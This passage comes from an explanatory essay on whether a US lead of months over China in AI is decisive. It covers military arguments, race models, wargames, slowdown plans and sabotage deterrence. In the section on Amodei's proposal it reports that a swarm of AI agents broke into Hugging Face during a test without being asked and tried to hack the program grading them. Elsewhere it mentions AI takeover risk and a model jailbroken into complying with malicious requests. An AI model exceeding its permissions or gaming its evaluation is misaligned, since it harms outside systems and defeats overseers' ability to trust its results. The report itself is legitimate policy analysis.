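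## Theory, history and exercises: whether a lead of months decides the outcome

A lead of seven months would probably not be enough for one country to dominate the other. It could be enough if AI research becomes far more than ten times as fast, or if cyberattacks alone can disable a modern military. Even a lead too short to be decisive can do harm, because two rivals who are nearly level have a reason to skimp on safety.

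### The case that months are enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Bostrom argues that whether the leading project gains one depends on how its lead over the next project compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days, even a small lead lets the leader finish before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. A lag of six or seven months matters most if the transition takes months or a few years, because either outcome is then possible.

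Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military argument in Situational Awareness. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He thinks superintelligence could produce a lead of that size quickly, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

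The argument has four premises. Superintelligent AI must speed up military research enormously. The leader must turn the research into working weapons before the follower can copy them or build its own. The weapons must be able to defeat a nuclear-armed country. And the leader must be willing to use them, or at least to make a believable threat.

Some arithmetic helps with the research premise:

lead in technology = lag in AI × speed of research compared with normal

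A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. The table also includes a much faster case and the 16-month lag from the earlier worked example, in which AI takes over AI research.

| Lag in AI | Research at 10 times normal speed | Research at 40 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 years | 23 years |
| 16 months | 13 years | 53 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 80 years |

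If military technology advanced at ten times its normal speed, a seven-month lag would equal about six years of normal progress, a much smaller gap than the coalition had over Iraq. Aschenbrenner's comparison therefore works for a lead of two or three years, and he mostly applies it to leads of that length. He also says that "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves explosively, but he bases that claim on other weapons, such as superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten a rival's leaders, and new bioweapons.

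### Factories, warheads and copies

The coalition had spent years before the Gulf War buying its weapons and training people to use them. *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, the political scientist James Fearon's essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is a leading statement of the sceptical view. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, sceptics such as Fearon point out that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production.

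That delay alone doesn't remove the leader's advantage. If both countries need two years to turn a design into an army of drones, the leader still gets its drones seven months earlier. But they may not build equally fast. If America needed 24 months and China needed 12, a Chinese programme that started seven months later would finish five months sooner. Aschenbrenner himself says that China is better than America at building things. Although he expects robots to build the factories eventually, people would still have to build the first robots.

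Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. Iraq had none, while China has roughly 600 warheads. An American first strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave six, enough to destroy several cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones and shoot down whatever remained. Fearon replies that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to these methods. AI could also help a country hide and protect its weapons. Nobody can settle this in advance, but the attacker would need to be nearly certain that a strike would work, without ever being able to rehearse it in full.

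Copying weakens the argument further, because a rival could erase most of the lead by stealing the leader's model late on. This risk is smaller for a leader with good security and many more chips.

Hacking needs no factories, so the objections about production don't apply to it. If a lead of a few months can decide the outcome at all, it will most plausibly do so through cyberattacks.

### The American nuclear monopoly

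The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union.

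One reason is that America had few bombs, only about 50 in mid-1948. The Soviet Union also had a huge army within reach of Western Europe, and few Americans wanted another war. Meanwhile, spies inside the American project sent the bomb's design to Moscow, and Soviet scientists copied it. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the lead was also shorter than the United States had expected.

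This is evidence against the idea that whoever gets a revolutionary weapon first will rule the world. But it shows only that America did not use its monopoly to dominate, not that it couldn't have, and a more ruthless government might have tried.

AI also differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead more valuable. AI may speed up AI research, while a bomb does not help design the next one. A developer can also copy a finished model as many times as its chips allow, while fissile material took years to produce.

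Other differences favour the follower. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter America with in 1945, while China now has hundreds. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and its present lead in AI is about seven months. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but a government that claimed to have a decisive AI system would have trouble proving it without using it, and its threats would carry little weight if the other side didn't believe them.

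### Claude Mythos Preview

The nearest thing to a monopoly in AI so far is the cyber ability of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model of April 2026. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Mythos found security flaws that the best human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. JPMorganChase, which had tested such models itself, warned that an advance of this kind could widen the gap between countries overnight. Some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek" because it showed them how far ahead America still was, after DeepSeek's R1 had shown Americans how close China was.

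China had no known equivalent to the model by late 2026, and the forecasts described earlier imply that the lead will have lasted eight to ten months. There is no public sign that the lead gave America power over China. That is weak evidence, because successful hacking is secret, the two countries were at peace, and a private company controlled the model.

The case does show how a country can use a lead of months. Attackers can't exploit a flaw once it is fixed, so the leader can give its own banks and power companies time to fix flaws before the follower can find them. This works well for software that updates itself within days and badly for old industrial equipment that nobody has updated in years. The leader can also use the time to break into foreign systems and leave hidden access that may survive after the follower catches up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns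 that a country might then enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

### A model of the race

A lead also affects how carefully each side develops AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which every team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

score = capability − safety

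The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity", so a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1 and doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only so careful before the follower is tempted to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by cutting its own to just under 0.3. That gives the follower almost a 30% chance of success, and letting the leader win is worth nothing to it. The temptation disappears only when the leader has cut its safety to 0.2, because the follower would then have to abandon safety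 completely to keep up. The leader wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. In general:

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With enmity of 0.5, the same leader could choose a safety level of 0.4, because the follower now puts some value on a safe victory by its rival.

One unit of capability in this model is the ground a team loses by being completely safe, so a lead in months can be converted if we assume how many months complete safety would cost. For a seven-month lead, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

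| Cost of complete safety | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 42% | 0% |
| 24 months | 71% | 42% |

These show why a seven-month lead could be ample or nearly useless, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how much delay complete safety would require or whether any delay would be enough. Aschenbrenner similarly says that a two-year lead would leave room for safety work, while a two-month lead would leave none. He suggests that developers might need to delay by six months in the middle of the transition.

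### Why knowing more can make a race riskier

Armstrong and colleagues also compare races in which the teams have different information. The next table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
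| Two teams, enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity of 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, danger arises whenever the top two are close, even if both are strong, and that happens more often than all the teams being weak. The last row matters because several American companies are racing each other as well as China. In this model, a larger American lead over China doesn't help much if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are level with one another.

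The team with the best score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead in score))

With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning more. Teams that learn where their rivals stand relax if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

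AI could be on either side of that line. If more computing power reliably produces better models, the race is quite decisive, and published rankings that show two countries nearly level may increase the danger. If progress depends on unpredictable ideas, such rankings may do more good than harm.

Secrecy is also dangerous because a country may overestimate its rival, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. America rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one historical case for each combination of information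 and gap.

### What the models disagree on and leave out

A large lead can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but if they are very hostile, a larger gap raises the risk. A larger American lead could therefore make China more reckless if Beijing thought losing would be intolerable.

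An experiment with human players gives this some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done, so one side's unsafe choices could spread to the other. Governments have far more at stake than people in a laboratory game, and may be more careful or more desperate.

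All these models assume that making AI safer slows its development. It often does, but some safety work also improves the product, because a company can't sell or make much use of an AI system that ignores instructions. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues also fix each team's capability in advance, so they can't account for copying, theft or export controls. In both, teams choose their level of safety once and can't slow down later if their systems start to behave badly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead treats the race as a series of moves by America and China, which is closer to how governments behave.

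Whether racing makes sense also depends on how bad each country thinks it would be to lose. People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that supporters overestimate the prize and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. If both countries fear losing control of AI more than they fear coming second, racing is no longer the best response to a rival that holds back. The danger then is that each races because it doesn't trust the other to hold back, which is an easier problem to solve than a true prisoner's dilemma.

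### Crisis exercises

Exercises can include the misunderstandings and improvisation that equations leave out. The longest-running series is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. Cybersecurity repeatedly affected who was ahead.

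TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, and the simulated world was soon close to war. The exercise gives officials a good reason to think about how Beijing might react to export controls, but it isn't evidence of how Beijing would react, because the moderator decided that the ban raised the risk of invasion.

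RAND, an American research organisation, runs a newer series called "Day After AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how a simulated National Security Advisor leads the participants through an acute crisis for the United States, and they work out what it means and how to respond. Their responses therefore reveal something about how American decision-makers might think, but China's behaviour in the exercises comes mostly from whoever wrote the scenario.

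Running more games wouldn't turn them into forecasts. Runs of the same scenario share its assumptions, so an error in those assumptions would affect all fifty-two. Players can also take risks more freely than real leaders, because a game lasts two hours and they don't have to live with the consequences. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises are best judged by whether they reveal decisions that governments haven't prepared for.

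### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

The models and most of the exercises assume that both countries want to reach advanced AI first. Several writers think this assumption describes American fears better than Chinese policy.

Much of the evidence for a race is American. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no clear sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat America to superintelligence. It also notes that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in one. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's best models are civilian and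 have few or no links to the military. JPMorganChase agrees with Chan that China is betting on wide use of AI, and America is betting that the best models will bring a lasting advantage.

China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the newest Five-Year Plan makes AI central to upgrading industry. Neither goal requires superintelligence. But DeepSeek has long said it wants to build human-level AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. These are company ambitions rather than a national programme, but the same is true of OpenAI's.

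Public statements can't rule out a secret effort, but a large one would need many chips, and Chinese developers have been short of them. It is more likely that Chinese companies are chasing the American frontier for commercial reasons and that the government cares mainly about adoption and self-reliance.

That could change quickly. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it sees what AI can do. Triolo worries that American policy will bring this about, because a government that hears its rival describe AI as the key to dominance has reason to fear coming second. He thinks Beijing might even act against Taiwan if American companies seemed close to human-level AI. The missile race is a warning against overestimating a rival, since America spent heavily to catch up with a Soviet Union that was behind it. But waiting for proof that China is racing is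 also risky, because computing power takes years to build up and outsiders might not learn for months that Beijing had changed its mind.

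## Strategies one country can choose alone

Even without an agreement, a country whose rival is less than a year behind can try to extend its lead, slow down and use the lead for safety work, or threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects. These strategies conflict, because a longer lead gives the country more time for safety work but also gives its rival more reason to attack.

### Extending the lead

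America can lengthen its lead by slowing China down or by speeding itself up, and Anthropic makes the fullest case for doing both. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes tighter export controls and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The strategy doesn't require any particular starting lead, but controls usually take a year or more to affect released models.

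Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months partly for safety. It argues that companies in a close race release models without proper testing, and that governments hesitate to regulate them. It also fears what China's government would do with the best models. If a Chinese developer had built something like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

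Policy can greatly change the balance of computing power. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten cites IFP's projections for 2026, in which America would add 31 times as much computing power as China without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large legal sales of advanced chips to China would have cut the ratio to about two.

Slowing China and speeding up America can produce the same lead, but only slowing China gives the world more time to prepare. Suppose America would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 31. Controls that delay China by five months would extend the lead to 12 months, and America could then wait until month 36 without being overtaken. If America instead got there five months sooner, in month 19, its lead would also be 12 months, but it could still wait only until month 31. Getting there sooner would still have some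 value, because American researchers would have longer to study the dangerous system before China built one.

A country can build data centres and power stations without rushing the research, because it can use the added computing power for safety work or for serving customers. American companies would need a strong reason to use it that way, since their investors expect the chips to produce better models.

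The main objection is that trying to extend the lead makes the race worse. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. Some of the people who describe AI as a race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War".

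Supporters of the controls can reply that Beijing was determined to replace American chips anyway. That is a good answer for chips but a weaker one for superintelligence, which Beijing might start to pursue in earnest if America openly tried to dominate through AI.

China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes a 2025 truce in which Beijing, in return for lower tariffs, guaranteed supplies of rare earths, which are metals used in missiles, drones and other advanced products. Chan told the outlet that America's AI boom also depends on many Chinese data-centre components. Pressing China too hard could therefore slow the construction of American data centres, the other half of the strategy.

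### What China can do from behind

China can try to close the gap or to make it matter less. The quickest way to close it would be to pool its chips in a single project, which could then have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But this would end the competition between developers that has produced China's best models. It might also prompt the US to pool its own much larger supply. Pooling would therefore help China most if China did it late and the US didn't notice in time to respond.

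Building a domestic chip industry is the opposite kind of bet, because China gives up computing power now to gain independence in the 2030s. This makes sense for a government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, however, China will have turned down foreign chips when it most needed them.

Releasing open-weight models helps Chinese companies win users without having the best model. According to Kumari, Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. One measurement company found that GLM-5.2 and two versions of Kimi could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracked, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Cheap models reduce the revenue that American companies can spend on chips, but they also leave the Chinese developers with less revenue. Anthropic says Chinese companies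 seem to be starting to keep their best models private.

Wide deployment could matter more than any of these. Alexander describes the Chinese hope that America will have a slightly better model answering questions in a data centre, while China's slightly worse one runs factories and pilots drones. He therefore thinks rules that burden American schools, hospitals and small businesses may hurt America more in this contest than safety rules for the largest AI developers would. His example is a Colorado law under which institutions that use AI to make decisions must check for discrimination every year.

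This plan can succeed even if China stays a year or two behind, as long as AI remains a tool that people have to install and adapt. If America builds superintelligence, that AI might handle deployment itself, and China's head start in using weaker models would matter little. But Bauschard points out that drones would still require minerals, components, factories and trained military units, and China is stronger than America in much of this.

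### Spending the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the best-known case for using the lead to buy time for safety. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training altogether. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI has been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer of 2026, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

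His plan begins with outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this whether or not others do. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek wider agreements with authoritarian countries.

Amodei says that without China's agreement, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He expects Chinese projects to ignore dangers that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he thinks China could use them to dominate democracies militarily.

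If China keeps advancing at its normal pace, simple arithmetic shows how long America can slow down before it is level:

months at reduced speed = lead in months ÷ (1 − share of normal speed)

| Lead | Complete stop | At half speed | At three-quarters speed | Safety research done during a complete stop, if AI triples its pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 12 months' worth |
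| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 21 months' worth |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 36 months' worth |

American developers reach the dangerous level seven months later than they could have, whether they stop for seven months or run at three-quarters speed for 28 months. The last column shows why the date of the slowdown matters. If AI systems triple the pace of safety research, seven months of work with them would be worth 21 months without them, although people may not be able to check the results that quickly.

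Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. The present lead of six to seven months is about half the minimum of one year, which helps explain why he wants both tighter export controls and a slowdown. Anthropic hopes the controls will produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as much time as his slowdown would use up.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because the relevant lag during a slowdown is the forward-looking one, which scaling01 put at 11 months in July 2026. American companies would also release fewer new models for Chinese developers to copy, which might slow China's progress.

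No company can use the national lead on its own, though. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would overtake it long before a Chinese developer did. The leading companies would have to slow down together, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. President Trump opposes slowing down, so for now nobody is in a position to use America's lead for that purpose.

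### How large a lead is enough

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Several told her that America needed stricter controls first. She concludes that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

Qian also thinks much of the fear of China has little to do with the measured lag. People point to China's talent, electricity or data, often mistaking resources for ability. For example, only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, and developers in both countries train largely on the same Western websites, which weakens the claim that surveillance gives China a data advantage. Raw data also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute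 by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

Someone who wants a larger lead for the sake of safety ought to be able to name a figure. A simple version is:

lead needed = planned slowdown + reserve + margin for error in measuring the lag

A government that wanted a year for safety work, three months in reserve, and three more in case it had misjudged China would need an 18-month lead. Others might choose different numbers, but they could debate the figure once the government had stated it. If the government refuses to name any figure, Beijing and domestic critics have reason to suspect that it will never slow down.

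Alexander argues that ordinary safety rules need hardly any lead. In 2025 he estimated that testing the next generation of models for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, about 0.1% of the cost of training one. Employees of AI companies told him that the true cost, including staff and delays, was probably closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the rules that campaigners might ask for next. Together, these costs would reduce America's tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

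His figures also allow a conversion into time. He takes a tenfold advantage to be worth one to two years, so:

time lost = value of a tenfold advantage × ln(1 + extra cost) ÷ ln(10)

An extra cost of 2% would set America back three to six days. Even if Alexander were wrong and the cost were 10%, America would lose two weeks to a month. This is a strong reply to the claim that any regulation would let China win the race. It doesn't apply to Amodei's plan, which is a deliberate slowdown of many months.

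Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, does defend a deliberate slowdown. He would limit the compute that companies spend on research but let them continue to sell AI. He thinks America's real advantage is having nine times China's computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. (Epoch AI's estimates put the ratio closer to seven.)

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two have equally good models. If America used up its seven-month lead, it could then keep level with China while using less than a third of its compute for research. If it returned to full speed, it would gain 0.9 months on China each month and recover the lead in about eight months.

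But American developers already have this advantage. If it worked as Parrack describes, China's lag should be growing by most of a month every month, and it isn't. Copying may be cancelling the benefit, or the benefit may appear only once AI does most of the research. America would be unwise to use up its entire lead before finding out which explanation is right. The advantage would also disappear if China pooled its chips and American companies didn't.

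Parrack's argument about deployment is stronger. If China used half of its compute for research and a single American developer matched that amount, America would have 8.5 units of compute left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If five American developers each matched it, the ratio would still be 13 to one. America could run many more AI workers, including ones that defend its networks, even if Chinese models were equally good.

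He adds that slowing down may lose less time than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. More careful development might have avoided some of that delay. It would also give companies time to improve their security, without which China could erase the lead by stealing the models' weights.

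### Plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave people in the field a common vocabulary for these choices in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Each letter describes how much political will exists and how much time that will can buy:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
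| B | The US government, which makes a longer lead a top security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, with little help from government | Months |
| D | A small group of employees at a company that won't slow down | Almost none |

No one can simply pick the best plan. A company in a Plan D world can't choose Plan A, but its employees can prepare research that would be useful if the politics improved. Amodei's proposal lies between Plans B and C. He wants government help to extend the lead, but so far only a few companies have promised anything.

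AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical Plan A world, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin, so the US can't carry out the plan alone.

The best-developed advice for a country or company acting alone concerns Plan C. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* condenses a rough draft of this advice, which assumes that a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead. The company improves its AI until the AI could take over both AI research and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. It hands the work over to the AI with a little of the lead left, because the AI will also need time to proceed carefully.

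The pause comes late because better AI can do more safety work per month, as the last column of the earlier table shows. If the company's security is poor, an earlier slowdown may be better. If China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, America loses almost none of its lead by slowing down, because China slows down too. American companies could then match the pace that China would manage by itself.

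The draft says that a lead of this size can achieve little, and it describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. It also discusses whether a responsible leader should stop completely, let others overtake it and give them its safety research. Few chief executives would agree to that, and a competitor might ignore the research.

### Deterrence through sabotage

A country that doubts it can stay ahead, or is already behind, may try to stop its rival from pulling far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a theory of how this might work. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the businessman who in January had told Trump to win the AI war.

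They call the theory mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. If one country is about to build superintelligence, its rivals expect to lose, either because the country keeps control of the AI and dominates them or because it loses control and everyone suffers. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project. If every government knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and all should hesitate to try.

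Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies find out what the rival is building and where |
| Covert sabotage | Hackers or insiders spoil the training data, weights or training run |
| Open cyberattack | An attack disables a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station |
| Physical attack | Missiles or drones hit the data centre |
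| Wider hostilities | A government threatens targets unrelated to AI |

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks should be enough. To keep the arrangement stable, it recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to each other, build data centres away from cities and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI. Inspections could reassure each side that the other isn't cheating.

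Unlike the other strategies, MAIM doesn't need a lead. It does need enough warning:

time left to act = length of the final sprint − time to detect it − time to prepare an attack

If automated research takes 12 months to produce superintelligence, a rival that needs four months to notice and two more to prepare still has six months left. If the research takes only three months, superintelligence arrives before the rival notices.

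Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but progress in AI is gradual and much of it is invisible from outside. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used for customers or for research. If OpenAI had moved all the chips that served its customers in 2025 to research, its research compute would have roughly doubled without any new construction.

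Supporters of MAIM reply that many people at AI companies talk about their work, and that spies can get into phones, laptops and office chat systems. This is plausible, particularly since the companies' security is not yet good enough to stop a determined government. But almost everyone recommends better security to protect the lead, and that would weaken MAIM, which works better if both countries remain somewhat easy to spy on.

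The red line is also unclear. The obvious candidate is the point at which AI takes over AI research, but that happens gradually. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew during 2026, and Beijing could reasonably have drawn the line at 10%, at 50% or nowhere. There is no public sign that it threatened anything, which might mean that it doesn't share the theory or that it thinks the line is still some way off. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defends MAIM as better than the alternatives and argues that deterrence doesn't require perfect information or exact red lines. Vague threats have worked in other areas, but they also cause accidents, because each side has to guess what the other will tolerate.

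Sabotage might not accomplish much, either. In the earlier example, losing half its compute delayed the leader by five months, which is less than the follower's starting lag of seven months. An attacker would need to strike repeatedly, or destroy far more than half of the leader's compute, to prevent the leader from winning. Meanwhile, the leader would be moving its work to other sites and probably planning to retaliate.

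The leader may also become harder to attack as its AI improves. Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. A country that used its lead in this way could block its rival's milder forms of attack, leaving only the most dangerous ones.

That is the most serious objection to MAIM. Its supporters can point out that having many mild steps of escalation is safer than having no option short of war, and that political leaders may back down after the first warning. But the theory depends on both countries staying vulnerable to quiet sabotage until late in the race, and the country that is ahead will try to avoid that. MAIM is more convincing as a description of what a frightened government might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

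### Preventive attack and Taiwan

A follower that expects to remain seven months behind has little reason to start a war over AI, since it will soon have whatever the leader has now. It has more reason if it expects the lag to grow until it can never recover, because its chances in a conflict are better today than they will be later. Political scientists call a war fought for this reason a preventive war. It can happen even if both countries would prefer peace, because the leader can't convincingly promise not to use its future power.

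In the simplest terms, an attack looks worthwhile if:

loss from falling permanently behind × reduction in the chance of it > cost of the war

Suppose Beijing rates the harm of falling permanently behind at 100 and the harm of a war at 50. If it sees a 60% chance of falling behind, and an attack would cut that to 20%, the attack is worth 40 and Beijing stays at peace. If it comes to see a 90% chance, an attack that cuts it to 20% is worth 70, which is more than the harm of the war. The real decision would be far messier, but the example shows how American gains in the AI race can make a war more likely.

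Anthropic expects the opposite effect, saying an overwhelming American advantage would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". That may be true of a lead that already exists. But the danger is greatest while the United States is still building that advantage, when China can see it coming and can still act to stop it.

Taiwan is the most likely place for that to happen. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. China has claimed Taiwan for decades for reasons unrelated to AI, so AI would be an additional motive. But America depends on Taiwan's chip factories to increase its lead in compute.

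A war or blockade would hurt both countries' AI industries. China would probably lose the million or so H100-equivalents it rents abroad, along with new smuggled chips, which come from the same factories. America would lose most of its new chip supply, which is much larger.

A rough calculation shows why stopping Taiwan's chip exports might appeal to a desperate government. By estimates from spring 2026, America had about 14 million H100-equivalents and mainland China had 1.8 million, a ratio of about eight to one. If American supply stopped completely and Huawei kept making a million a year, the ratio would fall to about three to one after three years. In peacetime, it would very likely grow. Huawei might make fewer, since Chinese chip factories rely on foreign machines and parts, and America would get some chips from factories elsewhere. Even so, stopping Taiwan's exports could do more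 to limit the American advantage than anything China can do at home before 2030.

The harm would be enormous, including severe damage to China's own economy and a risk of nuclear war. Beijing would have to be very confident that AI would decide the future, and its current policies don't suggest that it is. America could face the same temptation if it discovered that China had secretly pooled its chips and was about to overtake it.

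The larger the American lead a forecast predicts, the less safely we can assume there will be no war. Both governments might tolerate a lag that stays near seven months. But if everyone could see that America was going to pull years ahead, peace would depend on China doing nothing drastic in response.

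## Agreements between the United States and China

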